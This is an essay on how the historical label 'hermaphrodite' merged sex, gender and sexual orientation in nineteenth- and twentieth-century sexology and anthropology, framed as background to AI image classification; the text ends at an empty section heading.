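# Merging sex, gender and sexual orientation in one label: the "hermaphrodite" category and AI classification

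## Sex, gender and sexual orientation, and how one label can merge them

Sex, gender and sexual orientation are different facts about a person. Sex concerns the body, gender concerns how people understand and present themselves as men, women, both or neither, and sexual orientation concerns who they are attracted to. From the 1860s to the mid-twentieth century, sexologists (doctors and scientists who studied sexual behaviour) and anthropologists often merged the three under the word "hermaphrodite", which could mean someone with an unusual body, a man who desired men, or a person who lived as the other sex. Many people now find the word offensive when it refers to a person. It nevertheless became an entry in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used to train image-recognition software.

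### The variables

Sex characteristics are bodily traits such as chromosomes, gonads (ovaries or testes), hormones and genitals. In most people, these traits are all typically male or all typically female. Sex assigned at birth is the sex recorded for a newborn, usually based only on how the genitals look. Intersex people are born with sex characteristics that do not fit typical definitions of male or female, and they can have any gender identity or sexual orientation. Estimates of how many people are intersex depend heavily on which variations are counted. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Discriminatory laws and policies, acts of violence and harmful practices* (2025) gives a range from 0.05 to 1.7 per cent of the population, and some variations become apparent only at puberty or in adulthood.

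Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. Gender expression is how a person presents through dress, hair, voice and manner. A transgender person has a gender identity that differs from the sex assigned at birth, and a cisgender person has one that matches it. "Non-binary" covers identities that are not exclusively male or female.

Sexual orientation describes which sexes or genders a person is attracted to. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), which a US expert panel wrote for the National Institutes of Health, divides it into attraction, identity and behaviour. These can differ. For example, a man may be attracted to men and have sex only with women. People normally define orientation by comparing a person's own sex or gender with that of their partners, so a mistake about the person's sex or gender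 can lead to a mistake about their orientation.

Three invented women show how freely the variables can combine.

| | Ana | Bea | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex characteristics | intersex | typically male | typically female |
| Sex assigned at birth | female | male | female |
| Gender identity | woman | woman | woman |
| Gender expression | masculine | feminine | feminine |
| Attracted to | men | men | women |

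Ana is intersex, cisgender and heterosexual. Bea is transgender and heterosexual. Carla is a lesbian whose body and clothes don't set her apart from most other women.

The variables do correlate, however. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates and characteristics of LGBTI+ populations in Australia* (2024), 2.9 per cent of cisgender men and 3.7 per cent of cisgender women reported being gay, lesbian, bisexual or otherwise not heterosexual, compared with 15.1 per cent of trans men, 20.8 per cent of trans women and 75.0 per cent of non-binary people. New Zealand's 2023 census shows the same pattern at quite different levels. In Stats NZ's *LGBTIQ+ population of Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025), only 53.5 per cent of trans men and 56.0 per cent of trans women reported being heterosexual, against roughly nine in ten cisgender people. Some of the difference between the countries must come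 from method. The Australian estimates, which the bureau calls experimental, pool several household surveys conducted mostly through face-to-face interviews, while the New Zealanders not counted as heterosexual include people who declined to answer. In both countries, knowing that someone is transgender changes the odds that they are heterosexual but does not establish their orientation.

### Labels and the people who apply them

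A classification label is a word or code that stands for a category. It should ideally come with a definition, because the same label can stand for different categories. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Standard for Sex, Gender, Variations of Sex Characteristics and Sexual Orientation Variables* (2021), for example, uses the code X under "sex" for people whose recorded sex at birth was something other than male or female, and under "gender" for people who describe themselves as non-binary. If someone copies a column of these codes into another database without its heading, users can't tell whether it records sex or gender.

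A taxonomy is an organised set of labels, often a tree in which broad categories contain narrower ones. Its designers decide in advance which distinctions its users can record.

Annotators are people who assign those labels to items such as photographs or sentences. They often know nothing about the person in a photograph except what it shows, so they have to guess. In Australian surveys, by contrast, the bureau's standard requires interviewers to ask the sex and gender questions as written, and government guidelines warn against judging either from a person's name, voice or appearance.

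Ground truth is the set of labels developers use to train and score a model. Despite the name, these labels may be annotators' guesses. If a guess is wrong, a model that repeats it is still scored as correct.

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a face, and returns one of the labels in the taxonomy, usually with a confidence score. Developers train it by adjusting it until its outputs match the ground truth on many examples. If the ground truth lacks a distinction, high accuracy is not evidence that the classifier can make that distinction.

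We can describe a person with a list of variables, *x* = (*c*, *b*, *g*, *e*, *o*), for sex characteristics, sex assigned at birth, gender identity, gender expression and sexual orientation. If, crudely, *b* has two possible values and each of the others has three, there are 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 162 possible lists, some of them very rare in practice. A label is a function *f* of the list. In this example, *f*(*x*) is "atypical" if *c* is intersex, *g* does not match *b*, or *o* is anything but heterosexual, and "typical" otherwise. Twelve lists are then "typical" and 150 are "atypical". Ana, Bea and Carla all get the same label. Because *f* is many-to-one, nobody can work out a person's list from the label alone.

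A merged label is one label or data field that stands for two or more of sex, gender and sexual orientation. Merging is not always a mistake. "LGBTI+" is a merged label, but the Australian and New Zealand statisticians compute it from separate questions and keep the separate answers. Some cultures also have their own words that span these variables. Stats NZ gives the example of *takatāpui*, which includes Māori of diverse genders, sexualities and sex characteristics. Merging loses information when only the merged label is stored, or when someone reads it as a single variable.

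### Three ways of merging

Substitution means measuring one variable and reporting it under the name of another. The standard example is recording sex and calling it gender. According to the National Academies, most data collection instruments use a single question for both, and some don't specify which one the question measures. The habit persists because it rarely causes visible trouble. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *ABS releases Standard for Sex and Gender Variables* (2016) put agreement between sex and gender at around 98 per cent of people, and the bureau's later estimate that 0.9 per cent of adults are trans or gender diverse would put it closer to 99. But the errors all affect the same small group, and they can carry over into data on sexual orientation. If a clerk records Bea's gender as male, every table that derives orientation from that field will count her as a gay man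 because she is attracted to men.

Proxy inference means guessing one variable from another, as when someone infers orientation from gender expression. The correlation it relies on may be real, but the guess will be wrong for anyone who doesn't fit the pattern. An observer who assumes that masculine women are lesbians and feminine women are heterosexual will be wrong about both Ana and Carla. Proxy inference is close to substitution in practice, but a registrar who copies the sex on a birth certificate into a box marked "gender" is substituting, while a program that estimates someone's gender from a first name is inferring.

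A residual class is a single category for everyone who does not fit the main ones, whatever the reason. The most common way to create one is to add a third box to "male" and "female", often with good intentions. The National Academies judge a third option such as "intersex" or "transgender" a poor measure of either population. The Australian Bureau of Statistics explains why it fails for intersex people: many variations are not evident at birth, people may not learn of theirs until much later, and the box reinforces the mistaken idea that intersex people are neither male nor female. InterAction, an Australian intersex organisation, also objects that most intersex people are men or women, so a third sex category misplaces them. Even the bureau's own standard keeps a small residual class, because people who choose "a different term" for their gender are counted as "non-binary" in the published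 tables.

### Ten thousand invented people

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 20 are intersex, 80 are transgender and 400 are gay, lesbian or bisexual, and nobody belongs to more than one group. If a single label, "atypical", covers all 500, the label alone doesn't show which group a person belongs to.

| Group | People | Share of population | Share of those labelled "atypical" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
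| Intersex | 20 | 0.2% | 4% |
| Transgender | 80 | 0.8% | 16% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 400 | 4% | 80% |

Suppose a doctor opens a file marked "atypical". If the doctor takes the label to mean intersex and orders hormone and chromosome tests, that will be wrong for 96 of every 100 patients with the label. The most likely meaning is gay, lesbian or bisexual, but a doctor who assumes it will still be wrong for one patient in five, including every intersex patient. A few intersex patients may need treatment. OHCHR mentions the hormone therapy that prevents fatal salt loss in some infants with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited disorder of the adrenal glands.

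A census-taker who publishes the 500 as a count of intersex people overstates their number by a factor of 25. If the next census finds 550, fifty more people may have felt able to report that they were gay, or doctors may have diagnosed fifty more intersex variations. The two changes would call for different policies, but the total would be the same in either case.

The classifier's failure is harder to notice. A classifier that flagged all 400 gay, lesbian and bisexual people and no one else would miss every intersex and every transgender person. Yet it would agree with the ground truth on 9,900 people out of 10,000, for a score of 99 per cent. A program that never flagged anyone would score 95 per cent. If a buyer used the classifier to find intersex people, none of the people it flagged would be intersex.

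The 4, 16 and 80 per cent also depend on the population, so they may not hold where the same label is used elsewhere. In a hormone clinic that saw all 20 intersex people and only five from each of the other groups, two thirds of the "atypical" patients would be intersex. Someone who had learned what "atypical" usually meant in the town would misread it in the clinic.

Real proportions are close to the invented ones. Of the 910,600 LGBTI+ adults in the Australian Bureau of Statistics estimates, 80.9 per cent were gay, lesbian, bisexual or of another minority orientation, 20.1 per cent were trans or gender diverse, and 7.0 per cent knew they were born with variations of sex characteristics. New Zealand's counts give 84.1, 15.1 and 8.7 per cent. Each set adds up to about 108 per cent because some people belong to more than one group. A merged label doesn't show which group a person belongs to,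 or whether they belong to several.

Asking separate questions does not remove every error, and the intersex figures are the least reliable. Stats NZ found signs that some people had ticked the intersex box by mistake, so it restricted what it published. Such mistakes distort counts of small groups more than counts of large ones. If one in a hundred of the 9,980 non-intersex people in the invented population misread the question, about 100 false answers would outnumber the 20 true ones.

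### The word "hermaphrodite" today

Biologists still use "hermaphrodite" in a narrow sense. Individuals of a hermaphroditic species typically produce both eggs and sperm at some point in their lives, either at the same time or by switching from one to the other (Casper 2026, *Hermaphrodite, Gonochorist, and More*). Hermaphroditism is typical among plants, and *Explaining sex*, a paper on sexual selection, counts about 65,000 hermaphroditic animal species. Humans are gonochoric, meaning that individuals typically produce only one kind of sex cell, and intersex people usually produce one kind or none. So "hermaphrodite" and "intersex" are not interchangeable, and an earthworm, for example, is a hermaphrodite but not intersex. Casper describes a biology instructor whose student advised saying "intersex" instead; neither knew that the words mean different things. The word "sex" is also ambiguous,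 and *Evolution, Development, and the Incoherence of Sex* (Warkentin, Falk and Casper 2026) distinguishes seven biological phenomena that share the name.

In 2006, two societies of paediatric endocrinologists published a consensus that replaced the medical terms "hermaphroditism", "intersex" and similar words with "disorders of sex development". Acimi (2019), in *What Term to Choose*, quotes its finding that patients saw the older terms as "potentially pejorative". Rey (2024), in *The Approach to Patients with Disorders of Sex Development*, reports a proposal to change "disorders" to "differences", which its supporters consider less stigmatising, but disputes the idea that these conditions are not disorders. Many intersex people reject both versions, while others use them.

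There is more agreement about "hermaphrodite". Homosaurus' *Hermaphrodites*, an entry in a vocabulary for cataloguing LGBTQ material, revised with the intersex advocacy group interACT, calls the term "stigmatizing, imprecise, and misleading". It notes that some intersex people have reclaimed the word, and advises using it for an individual only if that person has chosen it. An annotator cannot tell that from a stranger's photograph.

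Dropping the word "hermaphrodite", though, does not by itself separate sex, gender and sexual orientation, which people once used the word to merge. Do modern AI datasets, face classifiers and inference tools still merge the three, and if so, how far does the comparison with the old category hold?

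## How sexologists used the word hermaphrodite

Doctors first used the word "hermaphrodite" to describe bodies. Eighteenth-century medical writers used it for a person with complete sets of both male and female sexual organs, and most doubted that such a person had ever lived. In his 1787 textbook of legal medicine, Samuel Farr also required a "perfect" hermaphrodite to have "a power of enjoyment from each" set, according to *Perfect or Perverted?*, Commonplace's history of how American doctors handled such cases. Sexual pleasure was therefore part of a medical definition of the word long before doctors had a theory of homosexuality.

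By the 1850s the meaning had loosened. The American authors Wharton and Stillé wrote in 1855 that the word covered every case in which unusual genitals left doubt about a person's "real sex". This made it a residual class that depended on the doctor's doubt, though at that point it included only people with unusual bodies.

### The gonadal rule

Wharton and Stillé discussed a case that the anatomist Neill had examined in Philadelphia in 1850. The dead person wore women's clothes and had large breasts and no beard, which suggested a woman. The broad shoulders and narrow hips suggested a man, as did the genitals, which at first glance looked like a penis with its opening on the underside. Neill opened the body and found a uterus, fallopian tubes and small ovaries. Because the outward signs conflicted, he relied on the internal organs and classified the case as "spurious hermaphroditism in the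 female". Doctors couldn't inspect a living patient's internal organs this way, and Commonplace finds that nineteenth-century doctors relied on dress, manner and other social signs about as heavily as on anatomy.

In 1876 the pathologist Edwin Klebs published a rule for classifying patients whose anatomy mixed male and female traits by their gonads alone. A patient with at least one ovary and at least one testis was a "true hermaphrodite". One with only ovaries was a "female pseudohermaphrodite", and one with only testes was a "male pseudohermaphrodite". Breasts, beard and the life the patient had led made no difference to the label. *Changing the Nomenclature/Taxonomy for Intersex* (Dreger, Chase and colleagues, 2005) dates the rule's wide acceptance to 1896, when George Blacker and Thomas Lawrence reviewed the recorded cases of true hermaphroditism and endorsed Klebs's division. Blacker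 and Lawrence also recognised the ovotestis, a gonad with both kinds of tissue, which Klebs had not.

Klebs's rule was one of several. Isidore Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire, a French anatomist, had earlier sorted cases by whether the person had extra organs or the usual number. Klebs's rule appealed to doctors partly because gonads were then a fashionable, if vague, explanation of sexual behaviour.

The gonadal rule is almost the opposite of a merged label, because it uses only one bodily trait. The merging came afterwards. Dreger and colleagues write that doctors expected the result to hold socially as well as medically, so a patient with testes was to count as male in ordinary life. The doctors were therefore substituting a finding about gonads for a judgment about whether the patient was a man.

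The rule was also hard to apply. Nobody could see a gonad inside the abdomen without surgery, or be sure of its tissue without a microscope. *Another case of hermaphroditism in man* (1924) describes a patient with two swellings. A surgeon removed the left one, which proved to be a sperm-producing testicle, and opened the abdomen to confirm that it held no uterus or ovaries. The author called the patient "an imperfect male" but, even after both operations, could not say whether the hermaphroditism was true or pseudo, because the right swelling had not been removed or examined.

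As observation improved, from about 1915, doctors increasingly met patients whose gonads indicated one sex and whose appearance and life indicated the other. In androgen insensitivity syndrome, for example, the body does not respond normally to male hormones, and a woman of ordinary appearance can have testes. Because of the testes, Klebs's rule classified her as a male pseudohermaphrodite. Doctors began to keep two labels for such patients, a "sex" based on the gonads and a social one based on appearance. Some then hid the diagnosis from the patient, and others operated on children to make their bodies match the social label. The rule was still in textbooks in 2005, when Dreger and colleagues asked doctors to stop using every term based on "hermaphrodite". One member of the group had once had to calm a woman after a junior doctor found testes and told her that she was "really" a man.

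A ruling on someone's sex also changed how their relationships were classified. If a patient lived as a man with a woman, and a doctor decided that the patient was female, the couple would now count as homosexual, although neither partner had changed. Doctors dreaded this, and they judged their operations largely by whether the patient could marry and have intercourse with the other sex. Commonplace reports that some preferred castration and lifelong celibacy to a homosexual relationship.

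### Hermaphrodites in mind

A physician who consulted Richard von Krafft-Ebing, the leading psychiatric authority on sex in the late nineteenth century, recalled that when he was a student, an old man sitting next to him at the opera made advances to him. The student had heard about hermaphrodites in the clinics, and he took the man's sexual interest in him as a sign that the man was one. He was curious to see, but fled when he found that the man's genitals were plainly male.

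By then, medical writers had found a way to keep the inference without the claim about the body. In 1858 Johann Ludwig Casper, who examined men for the Berlin courts, proposed that some men's desire for men was inborn and amounted to a mental hermaphroditism. He thought other men acquired it through excess. Casper meant "hermaphroditism" figuratively and did not expect any of these men to have ovaries.

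Karl Heinrich Ulrichs, a lawyer who himself desired men, turned the idea of the hermaphrodite into a theory. In pamphlets from 1864 on, he argued that a man who loved men had a female soul in a male body. This was an advance on the student at the opera because it separated desire from anatomy, but it tied desire to gender instead. Ulrichs treated loving men as a female trait, so a man who loved men had to be partly a woman. Later doctors called the condition sexual inversion. The theory would imply that Carla, the feminine lesbian in the earlier example, has a man's mind, even if she said otherwise.

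Ulrichs soon had to add a separate term for men who were attracted to both sexes, and one for women too, though he never met such a woman. Many doctors adopted the idea, but few used his vocabulary.

In 1870 the Berlin psychiatrist Carl Westphal published the first detailed psychiatric case of inversion, the history of a young woman who liked to dress as a boy, cared only for boys' games and, when she grew up, was attracted only to women. The English doctor Havelock Ellis, who retold the case in *The Study of Sexual Inversion*, counted her as inverted from her earliest years. He treated her childhood clothes and games as early symptoms of her orientation. He may have been right about her, but doctors could not tell from her case how many girls with the same habits grew up to love men, since those girls had no reason to see a psychiatrist.

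Krafft-Ebing had far more material. Oosterhuis (2000), in *Stepchildren of Nature*, describes a family archive with 1,386 of Krafft-Ebing's patient files, from 1871 to 1902. In *Psychopathia Sexualis*, first published in 1886 and expanded with each edition, Krafft-Ebing arranged inborn cases in four grades.

| Grade | What the doctor observed | Krafft-Ebing's term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Desire mainly for the same sex, with some for the other | Psychosexual hermaphroditism |
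| 2 | Desire for the same sex only | Homosexuality |
| 3 | Feelings, tastes and character like those of the other sex | Effemination in men, viraginity in women |
| 4 | A build that approaches that of the other sex | Androgyny in men, gynandry in women |

Krafft-Ebing's first two grades concern orientation, the third concerns gender, and the fourth concerns the body. He treated them as degrees of one condition, so he considered a very effeminate man a more advanced case than a man who desired only men. He used "hermaphroditism" for the mildest grade, where it meant roughly what "bisexuality" means now.

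Krafft-Ebing diagnosed Mrs M., aged 44, with psychical hermaphroditism. She had been in love with women since girlhood and had written sonnets to one of them. She had also enjoyed sex with her first husband, and at the time of the examination she was suffering from a passion for a young man. Krafft-Ebing judged that her desire for women was deeper than her desire for men. The definition didn't require a physical examination, but he recorded one. Her genitals and pelvis were female, her arms and legs were large and "of masculine form", and ladies' shoes didn't fit her.

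Krafft-Ebing's own cases often failed to match the scale. Mr Z., a Dutchman of 36, was attracted to men, but his voice, gait and build were masculine and he had never imagined himself as a woman. Ilma S. had worn men's clothes to earn a living, first as a tutor and then on the railway, and later fell in love with women. She told her doctors that they were wrong to think she felt like a man, and that in all her thoughts and feelings she was much more a woman. Krafft-Ebing agreed that her character was feminine. He distinguished gender from orientation when he described his patients, but combined them in his theory.

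Krafft-Ebing merged sex, gender and sexual orientation most fully in a second series, for people he thought had acquired the condition. The series began with a change in desire, then a change in character, and ended in the insane conviction of having changed sex. One asylum patient declared in December 1872 that he was a countess, and asked for women's clothes and a place in the women's ward. Krafft-Ebing considered such cases extremely rare, but he made them the last stage of a scale that started with a man's attraction to men and had no category for a transgender person of sound mind.

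American doctors adopted the vocabulary. William Lee Howard's "Psychical Hermaphroditism" (1897) concerned people whose genitals, he said, were usually normal. One patient, a man of thirty, told Howard that he loved men as other men loved women, that he seemed to be "a female in a perfectly formed male body", and that he had longed since childhood to be a girl. Howard's label covered both the first statement, which is about orientation, and the other two, which are about gender identity. *Hermaphrodites in Love* (Dreger, 1997) describes how the concepts of hermaphroditism and homosexuality converged in these years.

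Some patients may have got the idea of a female soul from doctors, since some certainly read the medical literature. Oosterhuis opens with a letter that a Latvian nobleman sent to Krafft-Ebing in 1900, in which he analysed his own childhood and heredity like a psychiatric case history and even added notes in the margins. But one of Ellis's correspondents, a music journalist of 64, had not heard or read anything about inversion when he wrote that he had "the sexual mind of a female" in a man's frame. The idea evidently fitted some people's experience, but not that of the manual worker who opens Ellis's collection of cases, a keen sportsman of exceptional physique whose one strong attachment was to another man.

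Ellis used "psychosexual hermaphrodite" sparingly, for people who found satisfaction with both sexes. In 1895 he reported that six of his inverted subjects belonged under that heading. Twenty years later he noted that "bisexuality" had become the usual word. His explanation of inversion was that each sex carried the latent characters of the other, which made everyone latently hermaphrodite, and that homosexual desire might be the mental expression of those characters. Reis, in a Brazilian dissertation on Ellis, writes of the "hermaphroditic bases" of homosexuality in Ellis's work.

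The replacement word, "bisexual", was not much clearer at first. It could mean having physical traits of both sexes or being attracted to both, and authors used it in both senses well into the twentieth century.

### Freud's objection

In 1905 Sigmund Freud treated mental hermaphroditism as a hypothesis that doctors could check. If a man desired men because he was partly female, he should regularly have other female traits, in his body and in his character. Freud concluded that such men did not regularly have them. Authors had reported slightly underdeveloped sexual organs in some inverted men, but by no means in most, and Freud judged inversion and bodily hermaphroditism to be totally independent of each other.

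The mental traits did not always occur together either. Freud pointed out that many inverted men were thoroughly masculine in character and that many looked for feminine qualities in their partners. Otherwise, he argued, male prostitutes would have no reason to dress as women. As for the idea of a female brain in a male body, nobody knew what distinguished a female brain.

Freud relied on other doctors' reports, ancient Greece and his observation about prostitutes, without a survey or set of measurements. The observation about prostitutes proves little about men who never paid for sex. He also made an exception for women, expecting masculine traits in inverted women fairly often. His argument was still good, because a theory that predicts a cluster of traits is weakened when the traits turn up separately. He kept the idea of a mixed constitution. *Freud Rejects Third-Sex Theory* (Bily, 2022)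 explains that he rejected a biological third sex because he thought all human beings were inherently bisexual.

### Hirschfeld's intermediaries

Magnus Hirschfeld, a Berlin doctor who led a campaign against the German law on sex between men, was the best-known defender of the third sex. He grouped hermaphrodites, people with some bodily traits of the other sex, homosexual and bisexual people, and people who dressed as the other sex under the heading "sexual intermediaries". This appears to be the broadest of the merged labels.

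Inside it, however, he kept four scales: the sexual organs, other bodily traits, sexual desire, and other mental traits. In 1910 he divided each scale into four components, each of which could be male, female or mixed. Sixteen components with three values each give 3<sup>16</sup> = 43,046,721 possible types, compared with 162 in the crude list earlier. Two of these types were the entirely male and the entirely female person, and Hirschfeld regarded both as ideals that no real person matched. In the same year he published a study of seventeen people who cross-dressed and reported that most of them were attracted to the other sex, which suggests that he did not take dress as a sign of orientation.

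He also measured orientation by asking about it. In December 1903 he sent students a question on whether their love or sexual drive was directed at women, at men, or at both. About 4.5 per cent answered both, roughly three times as many as answered men only. Critics such as the Berlin neurologist Albert Moll attacked the method and the interpretation. A postal survey on this subject at that date surely had problems, but it measured orientation without relying on physical features such as the students' hips.

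Hirschfeld did join the variables when he explained their cause, because he believed that all the intermediate types arose from an inborn constitution. In the 1910s, doctors began to look for this constitution in the glands. Hermann Rohleder assumed that bisexual people had a partly hermaphrodite sex gland and that autopsies would one day confirm this. He gave bisexual patients an extract of bull testicles and then a mixture of several glands, but neither worked. The surgeon Richard Mühsam transplanted testicular tissue into men, including one whom Hirschfeld had referred. In a later review of 27 patients, Mühsam claimed one lasting success, a bisexual man who had remained heterosexual since the operation. That man had already been attracted to women before the operation, so his case is poor evidence that the tissue had any effect.

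### Moths and X-rays

Krafft-Ebing had insisted that his four grades never passed over into actual hermaphrodites, since even in the fourth the genitals were fully male or fully female and the cause lay in the brain. The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt had crossed European and Japanese races of the gypsy moth and obtained offspring whose proportions of male and female traits depended on the races he used. He called them intersexes. By 1917 he had extended "intersexuality" to human beings and, unlike Krafft-Ebing, put homosexual people at the mild end of a continuous series that ran to bodily hermaphrodites.

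His evidence for the series was good in moths, but in human beings he had only an analogy. He had not examined homosexual people's bodies for the graded differences he saw in moths, and in 1931 he withdrew his claim about homosexual people. In the 1950s, doctors learned to read chromosomal sex from stained cells, and homosexual men had ordinary male results. In its early years, "intersex" therefore referred to orientation as well as to bodies.

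In New York, the psychiatrist George Henry collected the histories of forty men and forty women, most of them homosexual or bisexual, for his two-volume *Sex Variants* (1941). A committee formed in 1935 to study what it called sex variants sponsored his work. Henry's colleagues photographed the volunteers naked, measured them and X-rayed their skeletons, and a gynaecologist, Robert Dickinson, drew the women's genitals. They were looking for feminine builds in the men and masculine builds in the women.

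The researchers found no bodily mark that reliably set the volunteers apart. They could hardly have established one, because the study had no properly matched group of heterosexual people. They could not interpret a man's broad hips, for example, without knowing how many other men had them. Henry still described his subjects' hips, hair and voices as masculine or feminine. Benjamin Karpman, who reviewed the book for American psychiatrists in 1943, thought the money would have been better spent on an abridged translation of Hirschfeld.

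### Whether "lumping" is a fair charge

The charge comes mostly from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In Oosterhuis's summary, Foucault held that "sexuality" did not exist as a single thing until medical theories combined people's behaviour, bodies and emotional make-up. Some of his followers portrayed the doctors mainly as agents of control. Chiang, in *Historicizing the Emergence of Sexual Freedom*, objects that historians have treated the doctors as one group. He separates psychiatrists such as Krafft-Ebing, who defined new pathologies in the 1880s and 1890s, from reformers such as Ellis and Hirschfeld, who used the same vocabulary after 1900 to argue that variation was normal.

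Some writers also used the vocabulary of hermaphroditism to oppose imprisoning people for homosexuality. Ulrichs devised the idea of the female soul to demand legal recognition for men like himself, including the right to marry each other. He argued that if the desire was inborn, the state could not justly punish it. Krafft-Ebing was among the first to sign Hirschfeld's petition against Paragraph 175, the German law against sex between men, and late in life he admitted that his view of homosexuality as pathological had been one-sided. In England, the appendix to Edward Carpenter's *The Intermediate Sex*, a book in defence of same-sex love, includes an attack on public prejudice against "psychical hermaphroditism and sex-inversion".

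But the legal argument only requires a man's desire for men to be inborn, not feminine or related to his glands. Benedict Friedländer, a member of Hirschfeld's movement who later broke with it, rejected the third sex as a political construction with a clinical bias, and thought attraction to both sexes was so common that the ancients had taken it for granted. So good intentions explain why reformers merged gender with orientation, but they don't make the merger correct. It also failed to persuade the parliamentary commission that considered Hirschfeld's petition in 1904, which kept the law.

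The authors differ a good deal in what they merged.

| Author | Kept apart | Joined | Is the charge fair? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klebs | Gonads from all other traits | Gonads and social sex, once doctors applied the rule | Partly |
| Casper | Body and desire | Desire and a mind of mixed sex | Slightly; he offered little more than a metaphor |
| Ulrichs | Body and desire | Desire and gender | Yes, for those two |
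| Krafft-Ebing | Genitals from everything else; all the variables in individual cases | Desire, gender and build, as grades of one condition | Yes for the theory, less so for the case notes |
| Ellis | Attraction to both sexes from physical hermaphroditism | Desire and latent traits of the other sex | Partly |
| Hirschfeld | Organs, other bodily traits, desire, other mental traits | Their supposed cause, and the name of the group | Mostly not |
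| Goldschmidt | Little, in human beings | Desire and bodily sex, on one biological series | Yes |
| Henry | Sexual histories from bodily measurements | Desire and build, as a hypothesis | Partly; he tested the link but kept looking for it |

Krafft-Ebing is the hardest to classify. He recorded what Ilma S. wore, whom she loved and what she considered herself to be, so a reader of her case can still work out all three, which would be impossible from her grade alone. Hirschfeld's scheme lost much less information, as long as its users recorded the components and not just the word "intermediary".

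## How anthropologists used the word hermaphrodite

Anthropologists who wrote about "hermaphrodites" in other societies often had only a short visit, an interpreter and the person's unexpected clothing to go on, whereas sexologists could question their patients at length.

In 1902 S. C. Simms visited the Crow reservation in Montana for a Chicago museum, and people there told him that the tribe had three hermaphrodites. The history website OutHistory reproduces his note in *Simms' "He compelled these people to wear men's clothing," 1902*. Simms met only one of the three, whom someone had described to him as "half man and half woman". He wrote that this person wore a calico frock and a beaded belt, and had an almost gigantic build and an effeminate voice and manner. People also told him that the three were experts with the needle and the best cooks in the tribe. He reported nothing about anyone's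 genitals, but his informants said that the parents of the three had made them wear boys' clothes as children, and so presumably took them for boys.

Matilda Coxe Stevenson, who worked among the Zuni of New Mexico, made the same mistake and later corrected it. In a passage in OutHistory's *Stevenson's "Death caused universal regret," 1896-97*, she admits that after her first visit she mistook men in women's dress for hermaphrodites. She blames the Zuni habit of saying of such a person, "She is a man." The speakers probably used "she" for the person's place in society and "man" for the body.

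"Half man, half woman" has the same ambiguity, since it can describe a body or someone who does the work of both sexes. *Notes on the Hwame, Warrhameh, Kwiraxame, & Kwe'rhame* (2025) quotes a line from a story about a figure called Warharmi, which the anthropologist E. W. Gifford wrote down in 1931. Gifford wrote "a hermaphrodite" and put the informant's own words, "half man, half woman", beside it in brackets. His translation made the description one about the body, though the informant's words could have had either meaning.

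Some later writers referred to both body and desire without choosing between them. Dorothea Leighton and Clyde Kluckhohn wrote in 1947 that a few Navajo men had once worn women's clothing, "some of them probably hermaphrodites or homosexuals". In the extract in OutHistory's *Leighton and Kluckhohn's "Hermaphrodites or homosexuals," 1947*, they also suggested that bachelors in their thirties might belong to "these two types" and be hiding it for fear of white ridicule. They were treating bachelorhood as a proxy for both. According to OutHistory's *Hill's "Transvestites among the whites," 1943*, a Navajo man at a ceremony full of tourists jokingly applied similar reasoning to white people, saying that they must have far more transvestites than the Navajo because so many white women wore trousers.

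### Hill and the nádleehí

W. W. Hill, the anthropologist who wrote down that joke, had already published the best-known article on the subject, "The Status of the Hermaphrodite and Transvestite in Navaho Culture" (1935). It is about people the Navajo call *nádleehí*, which Hill spelled "nadle". Some Navajo people consider the word sacred and object to its use in academic papers. Wesley Thomas, a Navajo anthropologist, writes that outside its proper setting the word is only a label, like other Navajo or English words.

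Hill's title uses two English nouns, "hermaphrodite" and "transvestite", but he reported that the Navajo used one term, *nadle*, for both. Within that term, they distinguished "the real nadle" from "those who pretend to be nadle". The long extracts in *Female-bodied Nadle* (2025) show how Hill matched this distinction to his two English nouns.

| | "The real nadle" | "Those who pretend to be nadle" |
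| --- | --- | --- |
| Hill's English word | Hermaphrodite | Transvestite |
| How people recognised them | "You can tell them when they are born" | By behaviour, which might change at eighteen or twenty-five |
| Marriage | Said not to marry | Married people of either sex |
| Sexual partners | Apparently only men | Both sexes |
| Standing in the community | High | The same |

Hill distinguished unusual bodies from unusual clothes. By "hermaphrodite" he meant someone with visibly atypical anatomy at birth, which is close to the modern "intersex", though he relied on what people told him and examined nobody. His "transvestite" category merged different kinds of cases. It covered a boy who acted like a girl for some years and then stopped, a woman who did a man's work beside her husband ("just like two men working together"), and people with partners of their own sex. At least one of them had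 borne a child.

Hill's informants spoke of *nádleehí* with great respect. In the origin story they control all wealth, and in life they could head families, oversee the women's work as well as their own, and mediate disputes. One informant thought the Navajo would come to an end when the *nádleehí* were all gone. Hill then tried to compare this with one person's own experience. Two student summaries in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1935* describe what happened. Six days of questions produced little, so Hill asked more directly, and the person became visibly distressed. She was proud of the part *nádleehí* played in the myth but seemed ashamed when she talked about her own life, and she was reluctant to pose for a photograph in case Hill used it to make fun of her.

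According to one of the summaries, individual *nádleehí* had trouble believing that their culture esteemed them. One interview is weak evidence for that conclusion. The interviewer may well have caused the shame he recorded, since he was a stranger who pressed someone for a week about a very private matter.

### "Berdache"

Early European visitors to North America had called such people "sodomites" or "hermaphrodites", Will Roscoe, a historian of Native American gender roles, wrote in the magazine OUT/LOOK in 1988. The French word was "berdache", which meant a male prostitute. American anthropologists adopted it, and by the early 1900s they were reporting berdaches among the Arapaho, Cheyenne, Omaha and many other peoples. Many Native Americans now find the word offensive.

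Kath Weston describes "berdache" as a catch-all word that anthropologists used for a man, or less often a woman, who took on some of the clothing, work "and/or" sexual partners expected of the other sex. Any one of these three traits was enough, so seven different combinations qualified, and two people called berdaches could have had none of the traits in common.

Anthropologists also expected to find berdaches nearly everywhere. Leslie Spier described a few among the Klamath of Oregon, including five men and two women whom an informant could name. In the same passage, which appears in OutHistory's *Spier's "Transvestites or berdaches," 1930*, he supposed that they existed "in all probability among all other North American tribes".

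### Present or absent

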